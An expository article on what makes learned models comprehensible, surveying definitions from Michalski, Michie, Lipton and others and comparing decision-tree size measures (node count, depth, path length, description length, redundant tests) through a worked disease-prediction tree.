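# Comprehensibility of learned models: tree size and what makes a model understandable to people

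## What does it mean for a learned model to be comprehensible?

In machine learning, a computer program derives a rule, called a learned model, from examples. The model takes a description of a case, such as a patient's age and test results, and returns an output. When the output is one of a fixed set of labels ("disease" or "no disease"), the task is called classification. Some learned models consist of millions of numbers that nobody can usefully read. Others, such as decision trees and lists of if-then rules, fit on a page in words a person can follow.

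Comprehensibility is how well a given person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. Many authors call this "interpretability" or "understandability". Researchers who build readable models usually judge it by size, such as the number of nodes in a tree or its depth. Whether size is good evidence of comprehensibility depends on the definition, and researchers have been proposing definitions since the early 1980s.

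### A small decision tree

Suppose a program learns this rule from a hospital's records: predict the disease if a blood test is positive, or if the patient is old and smokes. A decision tree represents the rule as a series of tests.

```
Blood test positive?
|-- yes: DISEASE
|-- no:  Old?
         |-- no:  NO DISEASE
         |-- yes: Smoker?
                  |-- yes: DISEASE
                  |-- no:  NO DISEASE
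```

Every test and every answer in the diagram is a node. The root is the node where all patients start, here the blood test. A leaf is a node that gives an answer, and a path is the series of tests from the root to one leaf. This tree has three tests and four leaves, so it has seven nodes. A patient with a positive blood test reaches a leaf after one test. A young patient with a negative result needs two tests, and an old patient with a negative result needs three, whether or not she smokes. A leaf's depth is the number of tests on its path, so the four leaves have depths of 1, 2, 3 and 3. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path, which is 3.

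Three yes-or-no facts give eight possible kinds of patient. The tree predicts the disease for the same five kinds that the sentence describes.

### Michalski, Michie and Lipton

Michalski (1983), in *A Theory and Methodology of Inductive Learning*, stated what later writers call the comprehensibility postulate. When a computer reasons from particular examples to a general rule (induction), the results should be symbolic descriptions "semantically and structurally similar to those a human expert might produce" from the same cases (quoted in Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*). Each component should be a single "chunk" of information that a reader can put directly into natural language, and the description should combine quantitative and qualitative concepts.

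The disease tree does well by this standard. Each test is a single chunk to a doctor and translates into a short phrase. The tree combines quantitative and qualitative concepts, since "old" means an age above some cut-off and "smoker" is a quality. A doctor summarizing the records might well write the same rule. A tree of the same shape whose tests compared weighted sums of twenty laboratory values would fail the postulate, because no expert describes patients that way, even though it would also have seven nodes and a depth of 3.

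Donald Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning 2*, listed intelligibility to the user as an aim of machine learning, alongside making information more accurate, more plentiful, or cheaper or faster to deliver. In 1988 he proposed three criteria for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) restate in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A system meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it receives more data. The strong criterion also requires the system to provide its hypotheses in symbolic form. The ultra-strong criterion further requires it to teach the hypothesis to a person, who must then perform better than someone who studied only the training data.

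A program that predicted the disease better from 10,000 records than from 1,000 would satisfy the weak criterion without producing a tree. Printing the tree satisfies the strong criterion, even if the tree has 5,000 nodes, because the criterion requires symbolic form but doesn't limit size. Only the ultra-strong criterion involves a reader. The disease tree could be easy to understand and still fail it, because people who can spot the pattern in the records themselves gain nothing from seeing the tree. To pass, a model must be both readable and hard for people to discover unaided.

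Accuracy was easy to measure and comprehensibility was not, so definitions of machine learning from the 1990s tended to keep accuracy alone. Muggleton and colleagues knew of no documented attempt, in the thirty years since Michie, to apply the ultra-strong criterion to a learning system. They blamed the lack of a workable test of comprehension, and modelled their own on the reading tests that schools set for children. The comprehensibility C(S, P) of a program P for a human population S is the mean accuracy with which people from S, after studying P briefly and without seeing it again, classify new cases drawn at random. Let E be the training examples and M(E) the model that a learning algorithm M derives from them. Michie's ultra-strong criterion then becomes

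C(S, M(E)) > C(S, E),

which is to say that people who study the model classify better than people who study the examples. (Muggleton and colleagues write their hypothesis with "at least as well", which a tie would also satisfy.) They tried this on a relation with the structure of "grandparent", disguised as fictitious chemistry. Participants could not learn the relation from examples, but they applied the machine's definition of it correctly.

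The condition that people not see the program again makes the task harder, because they must recall the disease tree from memory instead of consulting it. A nurse using the tree on a ward would presumably have it at hand. Muggleton and colleagues did not strictly follow the condition themselves, since in their first experiment they showed the program again beside the first question.

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complains that papers often claim their models are interpretable, but few define the word. He separates transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which accounts for a prediction after it is made and may leave the mechanism obscure. He then divides transparency by whether a person is supposed to understand the entire model (simulatability), its separate parts (decomposability), or the procedure that trained it (algorithmic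 transparency).

For a model to be simulatable, a person should be able to take a case and work through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. With the disease tree this takes seconds. For an old non-smoker with a negative blood test, the reader answers no, yes, no and arrives at "no disease". Lipton noted that the total number of nodes in a tree may grow much faster than the length of a path. A tree with ten tests on every path has 2,047 nodes, but a reader following one patient through it answers ten questions. Lipton therefore suggested two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. He conceded that "reasonable" time is subjective, but human capacity is limited, so he concluded that no family of models is interpretable by nature and that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list could be less transparent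 than a compact neural network.

Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. The disease tree meets this requirement as long as its labels stay in place. If "smoker" were changed to "feature 17", the tree would keep its shape, size and predictions, but a reader would no longer know what the last test is about. Even with good labels, the parts of a tree cannot be fully understood separately. The smoking test applies only to old patients with a negative blood result, and someone who read that node alone might wrongly conclude that the model predicts disease for every smoker. Lipton gives a similar warning about linear models, which add up weighted inputs. The weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity.

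Algorithmic transparency, in Lipton's sense, means that people understand the learning procedure well enough to know, for instance, that it will settle on a unique solution when it runs on new data. The tree diagram doesn't show this, since a doctor could have written the disease tree by hand, or a program could have grown the same tree by a method nobody has analysed. Not everyone counts algorithmic transparency as part of comprehensibility. Stefan Rüping, whose 2006 thesis is one of the starting points for Bibal and Frénay's *Interpretability of Machine Learning Models and Representations* (2016), held that a model's interpretability does not depend on whether people understand the process that generated it. Rüping seems right for a reader who has a finished tree, but Lipton's point matters more to an organisation that will retrain the model every month.

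The three-way split is still in use, though its meaning has shifted a little. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models under the same headings, but describes algorithmic transparency as openness of the mathematical process from input to output, which for a small tree is hard to distinguish from simulatability. The paper keeps its standard decision trees simulatable by limiting their maximum depth, a restriction on the model that doesn't depend on whether anyone tries to follow the resulting tree.

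### Why the model alone does not settle it

Several of these definitions already mention a person: Michalski's expert, Michie's pupil, and Lipton's reader with a reasonable amount of time. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues state explicitly that understandability depends on both the model and the human. They define explainability only for "a certain audience", whose cognitive skills and goals matter alongside the properties of the model.

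The same disease tree may be easier for some readers to understand than for others. Muggleton and colleagues call a term public for a population if every member already has it as background knowledge, and private otherwise. "Smoker" is public for nearly everyone. The name of a particular blood test may be public for haematologists but private for their patients, who could follow the tree's branches correctly without knowing what the test is. Expertise also changes how much information a person can treat as one chunk. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) give the example of a clinician who groups autism and ADHD together as developmental conditions. They also suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model if it confirms facts they know, while a hospital ethicist may have a narrower interest in whether the decisions are ethical.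 They present these ideas as hypotheses, but the ideas make it unsafe to assume that one ranking of models holds for all readers.

The task matters just as much. Take three things that someone might want from the disease tree:

- To classify one patient, the reader follows a single path and answers at most three questions.
- To say which patients the tree classes as diseased, the reader has to find both "disease" leaves and combine the conditions on the two paths.
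- To say what would change the prediction for an old smoker with a negative blood test, the reader must look for a neighbouring leaf with the other answer. Giving up smoking would change the tree's output, whatever it did for her health.

A person could do the classification correctly and still struggle with the description. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a related distinction between local interpretability, knowing the reasons for one decision, and global interpretability, knowing the patterns in the model as a whole. Someone turned down for a loan needs local interpretability, while an auditor looking for bias across all applicants needs global interpretability. Doshi-Velez and Kim add time as a separate condition. A person making a decision at the bedside has little time, whereas a scientist may spend hours or days on a model. Rüping made the time limit part of interpretability itself because,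 as Bibal and Frénay explain, a person with infinite time could arguably understand any model.

The disease tree has seven nodes in all of these cases. Since its size stays the same while its comprehensibility varies, size cannot be a measure of comprehensibility. Size may still be a useful predictor if larger trees turn out to be harder for a particular group of people doing a particular task, but only observing people can show whether they are.

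Studying the model alone still has practical advantages. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues observe that it is hard to gauge objectively whether someone has understood something, while researchers can examine a model's internals objectively. Bibal and Frénay add that a learning algorithm can include a node count among the quantities it optimises, which it cannot do with the reactions of a group of users. Counts are also easy to compute, and two laboratories will get the same result. These advantages do not show that counts measure comprehensibility accurately.

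### Where node counts stand

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort the ways of evaluating interpretability into three levels, according to who takes part and what they do.

Application-grounded evaluation tests a model with real users doing the real task. For the disease tree, doctors would use it to diagnose actual patients, and the researcher would check whether they made fewer errors. A proper baseline is how well explanations written by people help other people do the same task. This kind of study is expensive and slow, but it gives the strongest evidence because it tests the model in its intended use.

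Human-grounded evaluation still tests people but gives them a simpler task, so that lay participants can take part. The researcher might show them the tree and an invented patient and ask what the tree would output, whether or not that output is medically correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this task, which is close to Lipton's simulatability, forward simulation. They also describe counterfactual simulation, in which participants say what would have to change for the model to give a different output, and forced choice, in which participants pick the better of two explanations. Unlike the two simulation tasks, forced choice records a preference, and a person may prefer a tree that she misreads.

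Researchers can measure even a single notion of comprehensibility, such as simulatability, in different ways. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists for measuring it. One earlier study measured the distance between a person's estimate and the model's true output, while the 2020 paper's survey counted correct answers to multiple-choice questions.

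The choice of participants is another difficulty. Bibal, Dumas and Frénay (2019), in *User-Based Experiment Guidelines for Measuring Interpretability in Machine Learning*, advise matching them as closely as possible to the experts who will use the model, and note that three of the well-known experiments on trees and rules all enrolled students. They partly defend this practice because students who have taken the same courses differ less from one another, which makes the effect of the model easier to isolate. But students lack the stock of medical chunks that a physician has.

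Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. The researcher chooses a formal property as a proxy for interpretability and scores models on it. Node counts, depth and all other size proxies belong at this level, as does the cap on depth in the 2026 paper. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept such work when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Otherwise, they consider it most appropriate for model classes or complexity penalties that experiments with people have already validated. They give two examples, improving the accuracy of an interpretable model class and producing sparser models than a rival method, and state that both assume someone has run those experiments.

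For tree size, that assumption was doubtful for a long time. Size is among the most common heuristics for interpretability, according to Bibal and Frénay, and some authors justify limits on size with the psychologist George Miller's 1956 estimate that people can deal with about seven items at once, plus or minus two. The disease tree has seven nodes, three tests and four paths, and it is unclear from his estimate which of these a reader handles as items. In 2000 the machine-learning researcher Michael Pazzani wrote, in a passage Bibal and Frénay quote, that no study had shown that people find smaller models more comprehensible, or that size is the only factor affecting comprehensibility.

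The remark casts doubt on two assumptions. Anyone who offers a node count as evidence of comprehensibility assumes that people find smaller trees easier to understand, and if they offer no other evidence, they also assume that little besides size matters. Bibal and Frénay found the situation unchanged in 2011, and in 2016 they wrote that the question of whether heuristics "accurately model the understanding of users" was still almost unanswered.

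## How is the size of a decision tree measured?

Researchers measure the size of a decision tree by counting its nodes, leaves, conditions, tests per case, or the bits needed to encode it. These measures can rank two trees differently because they reflect different reading tasks. This is easiest to see when the two trees make exactly the same predictions.

The disease rule (a positive blood test, or old and a smoker) can also start from age, in three bands:

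```
Age?
|-- old:         Smoker?
|                |-- yes: DISEASE
|                |-- no:  Blood test positive?
|                         |-- yes: DISEASE
|                         |-- no:  NO DISEASE
|-- middle-aged: Blood test positive?
|                |-- yes: DISEASE
|                |-- no:  NO DISEASE
|-- young:       Blood test positive?
                 |-- yes: DISEASE
                 |-- no:  NO DISEASE
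```

A learning program could easily produce this age-first tree, because many programs choose one test at a time, beginning at the root. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Multi-Branching for Shallow Decision Tree Induction* that a poor choice at the root is hard to correct when the tree has to stay shallow. The table compares the age-first tree with the earlier, compact one.

| Measure | Compact tree | Age-first tree | Reading task |
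|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 7 | 12 | Looking over the whole diagram |
| Leaves | 4 | 7 | Going through the rules one by one |
| Total conditions | 9 | 16 | Reading every rule in full |
| Description length | 17 bits | 29 bits | Copying the tree out for someone else |
| Depth | 3 | 3 | Classifying the patient who needs the most tests |
| Average path length | 1.78 | 2.15 | Classifying a typical patient |

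Both trees give the same output for every possible patient, so they compute the same function, yet one has five more nodes. Size is therefore a property of the tree, not the function. The closest measure of the function's own size is the size of the smallest tree that computes it with a given set of tests. The smallest tree for the disease rule has seven nodes. Each of the three facts changes the answer for some patient, so every correct tree needs at least three tests, and three tests with two outcomes each make a tree of seven nodes.

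### Reading the whole tree

Let N be the number of nodes and L the number of leaves. In a binary tree, where every test has two outcomes,

N = 2L − 1.

Node count and leaf count always rank binary trees in the same order. A tree starts as a single leaf, and each new test replaces one leaf with a test and two leaves below it, which adds two nodes and one leaf. A paper that reports both counts therefore gives no more information than a paper that reports one.

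The formula fails for the age-first tree. It gives 13 nodes for seven leaves, but the tree has 12 because the age test has three outcomes. In general, a test with b outcomes adds b − 1 leaves, so a tree whose tests have more outcomes needs fewer internal nodes for the same number of leaves. A tree with ten leaves has 11 nodes if it consists of a single ten-outcome test and 19 if every test is binary.

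Authors also differ in what they count as a node. *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models* (2025) sets a "node budget" that limits only the internal nodes (the tests). By that count, the compact tree has size 3 and the age-first tree has size 5. A budget of 7 would permit a binary tree with 15 nodes in all.

The number of leaves has a more direct meaning. Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, point out that it equals the number of rules a reader can derive from the tree, since every path from the root to a leaf is a rule. The compact tree gives four:

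- If the blood test is positive, predict the disease.
- If the test is negative and the patient is not old, predict no disease.
- If the test is negative and the patient is old and smokes, predict the disease.
- If the test is negative and the patient is old and does not smoke, predict no disease.

These rules contain 1 + 2 + 3 + 3 = 9 conditions. If d(l) is the depth of leaf l, the formula is

total conditions = Σ d(l), summed over all leaves.

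The age-first tree has one rule with two conditions for old smokers, two rules with three conditions each for old non-smokers, and four rules with two conditions each for everyone else, for a total of 16 conditions. A test near the root is repeated in every rule below it. The blood test appears once in the compact diagram but four times in the rules, so the total number of conditions is a better measure for a reader who has the rules written out than for one who has the diagram. As trees grow, the number of conditions increases faster than the number of nodes. A full binary tree of depth 3 has 15 nodes and 24 conditions, and one of depth 6 has 127 nodes and 384 conditions.

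Description length is the number of bits it takes to send the tree to someone who knows the coding scheme but has not seen the tree. In one simple scheme, a single bit at each node marks it as a test or a leaf. Each test then takes log₂ A bits to pick it from a menu of A possible tests, and each leaf takes log₂ C bits to pick one of C answers. With T tests in the tree,

description length = N + T log₂ A + L log₂ C.

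Suppose the menu has four entries: blood test, smoking, old or not, and age in three bands. Naming a test takes 2 bits and naming an answer takes 1. The compact tree takes 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 bits, and the age-first tree takes 12 + 10 + 7 = 29.

Unlike the other counts, description length depends on what is inside the nodes. If a test also needs a cut-off age from a list of 64, that adds 6 bits. The total also depends on the coding scheme. With a menu of 64 tests instead of four, the compact tree would take 29 bits, even though its diagram would be the same. Description length is more useful to a learning algorithm than as a guide to what a reader has to do. The algorithm can add the bits for the tree to the bits for listing the cases it gets wrong, and look for the tree with the lowest sum.

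### Following one prediction

Newer papers also distinguish, as Lipton does, between the size of a whole model and the work of a single prediction. Guidotti and colleagues measure global complexity by a tree's depth and its numbers of nodes and leaves, and local complexity by the number of conditions on the path that one case follows. Park and colleagues argue that people usually inspect predictions one at a time, so they use path length as the proxy for the effort of inspection. They also report leaf count to show how much larger the tree becomes when its paths are kept short.

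Depth, the largest value of d(l), is the upper limit on local complexity. It limits global size only loosely. Each level of a binary tree can at most double the number of branches, so

L ≤ 2^d,

where d is the depth. A binary tree of depth 3 can have anything from 7 to 15 nodes, and one of depth 6 anything from 13 to 127. With three outcomes per test the ceiling is 3^d, or 27 leaves at depth 3. Both disease trees have a depth of 3, so a comparison by depth would find no difference between them, even though one yields nearly twice as many rules.

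Depth describes the worst case, which may be rare. To describe the ordinary case, let p(l) be the share of patients who reach leaf l. Then

average path length = Σ p(l) d(l).

Take a population in which 30% of patients are old, half of the old patients smoke, 40% of all patients test positive, and the blood result is independent of age and smoking. In the compact tree, 40% of patients need one test. Another 42% (negative and not old) need two, and the remaining 18% need three:

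0.40 × 1 + 0.42 × 2 + 0.18 × 3 = 1.78.

In the age-first tree, only the old non-smokers, 15% of patients, need three tests. Everyone else needs two:

0.85 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 2.15.

The ranking can reverse in another population. In a clinic where 90% of patients are old, 90% of those smoke and only 10% test positive, the average path length is 2.71 for the compact tree and 2.09 for the age-first tree. Most patients there are old smokers with negative tests, and the compact tree takes three steps to classify them while the age-first tree takes two. Average path length therefore depends on both the tree and the population, so a figure computed on training records may not hold where people use the tree.

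Counting tests also counts an attribute again each time a path tests it. A path that tests whether a patient is over 40, then whether she is under 65, and then her blood result has three tests but only two attributes, age and blood. Souza (2023), in *Decision Trees with Explainable Rules*, proposes explanation size, the number of attributes needed to explain how a tree classifies a case, as an alternative to depth and node count. In the disease trees, no path uses an attribute twice, so counting attributes on a path gives the same result as counting tests. Both counts include redundant tests, which *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) found even in trees that an algorithm had optimised to be small.

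Some questions require a reader to follow more than one path through a tree. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) defines question depth as the depth of the deepest leaf a reader needs to answer a given question. By this measure, which of the two trees is simpler depends on the question. To find out whether the tree predicts the disease for everyone with a positive blood test, a reader checks one leaf at depth 1 in the compact tree, but must go to depth 3 in the age-first tree because some patients with positive tests are old non-smokers. To find out whether it predicts the disease for every old smoker, she must go to depth 3 in the compact tree but only to depth 2 in the age-first tree.

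### Rule lists and the order of reading

A rule list is a series of if-then rules tried in order until one fits. In *Improving the Interpretability of Classification Rules Discovered by an Ant Colony Algorithm*, Otero and Freitas (2013) argue for measuring rule lists per prediction, because the usual measure, the size of the model, ignores how the rules produce a prediction. Suppose the first rule says that an animal with feathers is a bird, and the next says that an animal with two legs is a human. Read alone, the second rule would classify a pigeon as a human. It applies only when the first rule doesn't, so a reader who uses it has to check both. A fairer measure therefore counts the conditions a reader checks for each case and averages over the cases.

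The disease rule shows how much the order can matter. One list might read:

1. If the blood test is positive, predict the disease.
2. Otherwise, if the patient is old and smokes, predict the disease.
3. Otherwise, predict no disease.

Another list could put the rule about old smokers before the one about the blood test. Both lists have the same model size, three conditions. But if a reader abandons a rule as soon as one of its conditions fails, then in the population with 30% old patients she checks an average of 1.78 conditions per patient when the blood-test rule comes first and 2.15 when the old-smoker rule does. These are also the average path lengths of the two trees, because the reader checks the same conditions in the same order with each list as with the matching tree, apart from the extra age band.

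Someone who reads each rule to the end before judging it would check 2.20 and 2.85 conditions instead. Anyone who reports a per-case score has to specify which kind of reader they are assuming.

### Weighting the leaves

Total conditions and average path length look like separate measures, but both are cases of a formula that Piltaver and colleagues proposed. Give each leaf l a weight w(l), and let

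c₁ = Σ w(l) d(l).

If every weight is 1, c₁ is the total number of conditions. If the weight is the share of cases that reach the leaf, c₁ is the average path length. Weighting by cases favours trees that put common cases near the root, and a long path to a leaf that almost no cases reach hardly affects the score.

Their other measure takes account of how many branches the reader has to choose between at each test. Let b(i) be the number of outcomes of test i. Then

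c₂ = Σ w(l) × (the sum of b(i) over the tests on the path to l).

In a binary tree every b(i) is 2, so c₂ is twice c₁ and ranks trees in the same order. The two measures can rank trees differently only when some tests have more than two outcomes. With all weights at 1, c₂ is 18 for the compact tree and 39 for the age-first tree, where every path includes the three-way choice of age band. Weighted by cases, the values are 3.56 and 5.30. In Piltaver and colleagues' survey, both measures correlated with people's ratings of eleven small trees, but the number of leaves correlated at least as well.

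The weights can also express which class matters. A hospital might want short paths to "disease" because those patients need treatment quickly. It could then weight the disease leaves by their case shares and all other leaves by zero. In the population used above, both trees predict the disease for 49% of patients. Dividing the weighted sum by that share gives an average of 1.37 tests per such patient in the compact tree and 2.12 in the age-first tree. For patients classified as healthy, the average is 2.18 in both trees. The compact tree therefore saves tests, on average, only for patients predicted to have the disease, and a screening programme that cared only about clearing healthy people quickly would have no reason to prefer it.

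This flexibility makes the measure less objective than a plain count, because two laboratories may disagree about how much worse a missed disease is than a needless treatment.

### What papers report as "interpretability"

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use the simpler counts. Many limit depth before training, and the limits vary. Guidotti and colleagues limit their example tree to a depth of 3 and say this enhances its interpretability. Park and colleagues study limits of 4 or less. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, give results for depths from 2 to 6, which they call reasonable, and *Literati* (2026) allows a maximum of 6. A binary tree can have up to eight leaves at a depth of 3 and up to 64 at a depth of 6, so trees called "shallow" can differ greatly in size.

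A depth limit also gives designers a reason to make trees wider. Park and colleagues let each test divide a feature into several intervals. At depth 4, tests with three outcomes allow up to 81 leaves, compared with 16 for binary tests. Across 21 datasets, their method had the best average accuracy (balanced across the two classes) among single trees with the same depth limit. It also produced more leaves than the other single-tree methods, which reporting depth alone would not have shown. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend the method where short paths matter more than a small tree. They also write that no single global measure can fully capture interpretability.

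Other papers count leaves. *Temporally Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees* (2026) tracks the number of leaves during training, which starts from two or four leaves depending on the task. In two of its four tasks, the trees generally grew at first and later shrank, and the paper concludes that its method promotes "compact trees with high interpretability". *Beyond Point Prediction* (2026) measures the number of leaves and the length of the deepest path under the heading "Interpretability". Where a method needs more than one tree, it records the larger value. That is reasonable for path length, but for leaves it understates how much a person has to read. Someone who needs two trees with seven leaves each has to read 14 rules, but the recorded leaf count is 7.

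*Interpretable Clustering Ensemble* (2025) uses trees to sort cases into groups and measures interpretability by maximum depth and the average depth of the leaves. It omits the number of leaves because its own method and the two tree-based methods it is compared with all fix that number in advance. This makes sense when the number is fixed, but average depth would mislead when it varies. The two disease trees have average depths of 9/4 = 2.25 and 16/7 = 2.29, although one has four rules and the other has seven. The average also gives a leaf that one patient reaches the same weight as a leaf that a thousand reach.

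All of these counts treat every test as equal, and some recent methods depend on that. An ordinary tree splits on a single cut-off in a feature's values, but a node in Upadhya and Cohen's trees can send a patient left or right according to a shape function, which is a curve over those values. In their toy example, two such nodes replace six ordinary tests and reduce the depth from 4 to 2. They prove that for any number B, there is a function for which an ordinary tree needs at least B more tests than theirs. The size of the smallest tree for a function therefore depends on which tests the designer allows.

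Part of the reduction in size comes from moving complexity into the nodes. To build a shape function, Upadhya and Cohen's algorithm grows a small decision tree on one feature to divide its values into bins, then assigns each bin to a branch. All of this counts as one node. *Literati* builds trees of the same family and plots their accuracy against leaf count. On one dataset, trees with more complex tests needed 25 leaves to match the accuracy of an ordinary tree with 35, and on another they needed 20 instead of 40. These figures are for training accuracy, so they show that the trees fit the data with fewer leaves, not that they predict new cases as well. They also leave out the extra work of reading each test, which a description length would partly reflect. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that a shape function can be harder to interpret than a simple cut-off, and they call for studies with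 human participants.

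## Does tree size reflect what a reader has to take in?

A node count treats every test as one more thing for the reader to take in. We can see by logic alone that this count is too high when a path includes tests that its answer does not depend on, or when the same block of tests appears in several places. It is too low when a single node contains a calculation over many features.

### Tests that a path could do without

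In the compact disease tree, an old smoker with a negative blood test reaches the answer "disease" after three tests, but the blood test is redundant because the rule predicts the disease for anyone who is old and smokes. A doctor who reads the path as the reason for the prediction gets a reason that is unnecessarily long and also misleading, because it lists a negative result among the grounds for predicting a disease that a positive result would indicate.

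An abductive explanation is a reason with nothing to spare. It is a set of test results that guarantees the answer, and that would lose the guarantee without any one of them. In symbols, let f be the function that the tree computes, v the case, and E a set of features. E is an abductive explanation if

f(x) = f(v) for every possible case x that agrees with v on E,

and no smaller set contained in E has this property. For the old smoker with a negative test, E consists of age and smoking.

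Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, gave a simple way to find such a set. Their procedure drops each test on the path in turn and checks whether the case could now reach a leaf with a different answer. If it could, the test is put back. The compact tree has two "no disease" leaves, one for patients who are not old and one for old non-smokers with a negative blood test. An old smoker cannot reach either leaf whatever the blood test shows, so that test can be dropped. The other two must stay, because without the age test the case could reach the first leaf, and without the smoking test it could reach the second. On the path to the second leaf, the same procedure removes age and keeps the other two tests. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain a redundant test.

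Rearranging the tree does not help, because every tree for this rule has redundant tests, whatever its size. The rule allows only two irreducible reasons for predicting the disease: a positive test result, or being old and a smoker. A tree with no redundant tests would need exactly these two reasons as its disease paths. But an old smoker with a positive result satisfies both, and each patient follows only one path through a tree. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* proves more generally that a tree is free of redundant tests only if its paths are irreducible reasons that never overlap, and argues that functions allowing this are very unlikely to turn up in practice.

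Dropping the redundant tests also removes most of the difference in average length between the two disease trees. In the population where 30% of patients are old, the average path has 1.78 tests in the compact tree and 2.15 in the age-first tree, while the average abductive explanation has 1.60 and 1.66. The remaining difference comes from old smokers with a positive blood test. Their path in the age-first tree never reaches the blood test, so the explanation needs two facts where the blood result alone would be enough. If explanations may use any fact about the patient, not only those on her path, they depend on the function and not on the tree, and both averages can be 1.60.

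Redundancy can also grow without limit. Suppose an alarm should sound if any of m warning signs is present. The tree has to test the signs one after another, because as long as every sign tested so far is absent, the answer depends on the rest. On the last path to "alarm", the first m − 1 tests find nothing, and the sign found by the final test would have been enough by itself. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* proves that every tree that computes this function exactly has such a path, whatever order it tests the signs in. With 20 signs, the smallest tree has 41 nodes. Its alarm rules contain 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 conditions when written out, but 20 would be enough, one per rule.

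### How common redundant tests are

To see whether this matters for trees learned from data, the same three researchers trained trees on 67 public datasets with two programs. One was Interpretable AI, a package designed to produce readable trees, and they limited its trees to a depth of 6. The other, ITI (Incremental Tree Induction), prunes its trees but had no depth limit. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* reports that, on average, 32.1% of the paths in the Interpretable AI trees and 46.9% of those in the ITI trees contained a redundant test. These paths covered 20.1% and 37.7% of all possible cases, respectively. Those shares count every combination of feature values once, however rare it is in practice. By that count, the redundant paths in the compact disease tree cover 25% of cases, although only 18% of patients in the example population follow them.

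Redundancy did not follow tree size. With Interpretable AI, the tree for the "car" dataset had 43 nodes, and 86% of its paths were redundant. The tree for "bank" had 113 nodes, but only 5% of its paths were redundant, and the 121-node tree for "pendigits" had no redundant paths. Node counts therefore overstate what a reader needs by very different amounts in different trees, and no standard correction would fix this.

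In deep trees, a path can be much longer than an explanation of its prediction. One path in an ITI tree for thyroid data had 40 tests, while its abductive explanations used five or six features. Part of the difference may come from repeated tests of the same feature, since an explanation lists each feature only once.

The paper also examined 24 trees printed in textbooks, surveys and other publications. Every tree had at least one redundant path, and the share of redundant paths ranged from 11% to 80%. Like the compact disease tree, the first tree in *Classification and Regression Trees*, the 1984 book behind the widely used CART algorithm, has seven nodes, a depth of 3, and a redundant test on two of its four paths.

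Trees that an algorithm has proved to be the best trade-off between accuracy and size do no better. In published examples of these "optimal sparse" trees, between 55% and 75% of paths were redundant. One of these trees, with 15 nodes, predicts the result of noughts and crosses from the final board. One of its paths tests five squares and applies when there is an x in the bottom-right and top-right corners but not in the other three. The x's in those two corners are enough to guarantee the tree's answer. The algorithms aim to keep the number of leaves low, which does not necessarily keep each reason short.

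The paper concludes from this evidence that "decision trees ought not be deemed interpretable", provided that interpretability means having succinct explanations. Redundant tests count against a tree under that definition, but not when the goal is simulatability. A nurse who uses the compact tree to classify an old smoker has to look at the blood result first, because she cannot find the right leaf without it. Path length is the correct measure of her work because it includes this redundant test. When she then tells the patient the reason for the classification, the shorter explanation is better.

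Removing this redundancy takes little time. Checking one path requires at most one pass through the tree for each feature on the path, so the time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. In the experiments, removing the redundancy from an Interpretable AI tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it. A hospital could keep the tree for classifying patients and print the abductive explanation beside each result. The reasons would be shorter, but the tree would have the same number of nodes.

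### Irreducible explanations and shortest explanations

An abductive explanation has no unnecessary conditions, but a shorter one may exist. For example, an old smoker with a positive blood test has two such explanations, "old and a smoker" and "positive blood test". Neither contains the other, so dropping conditions from the first never leads to the second.

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied how hard it is to find the shortest explanation. They worked with free binary decision diagrams, which are like trees of yes-or-no tests except that branches may rejoin. Deciding whether such a diagram has an explanation with at most k features is NP-complete, so every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The problem remains hard for ordinary trees. A program can quickly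 find an irreducible explanation in any tree, but it may be unable to find the shortest one in a large tree.

Barceló and colleagues used results like this to compare families of models. They count one family as more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering the question takes less computation. Neural networks with hidden layers were less interpretable than decision diagrams on all three main questions the researchers studied. The comparison between decision diagrams and single weighted sums depended on the question. Finding the shortest explanation is easier for a weighted sum, but counting how many cases with certain known features get a "yes" is easier for a diagram. Finding the smallest change to a case that would alter the answer is easy for both. In a tree, a program can check each leaf with a different answer and count how many of the patient's features conflict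 with the path to it. For the old smoker with a negative test, both "no disease" leaves are one change away.

These results describe how computing time grows, which hardly matters for a tree small enough to read. A computer can try all 64 subsets of the tests on a six-test path. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their notion of interpretability is the right one.

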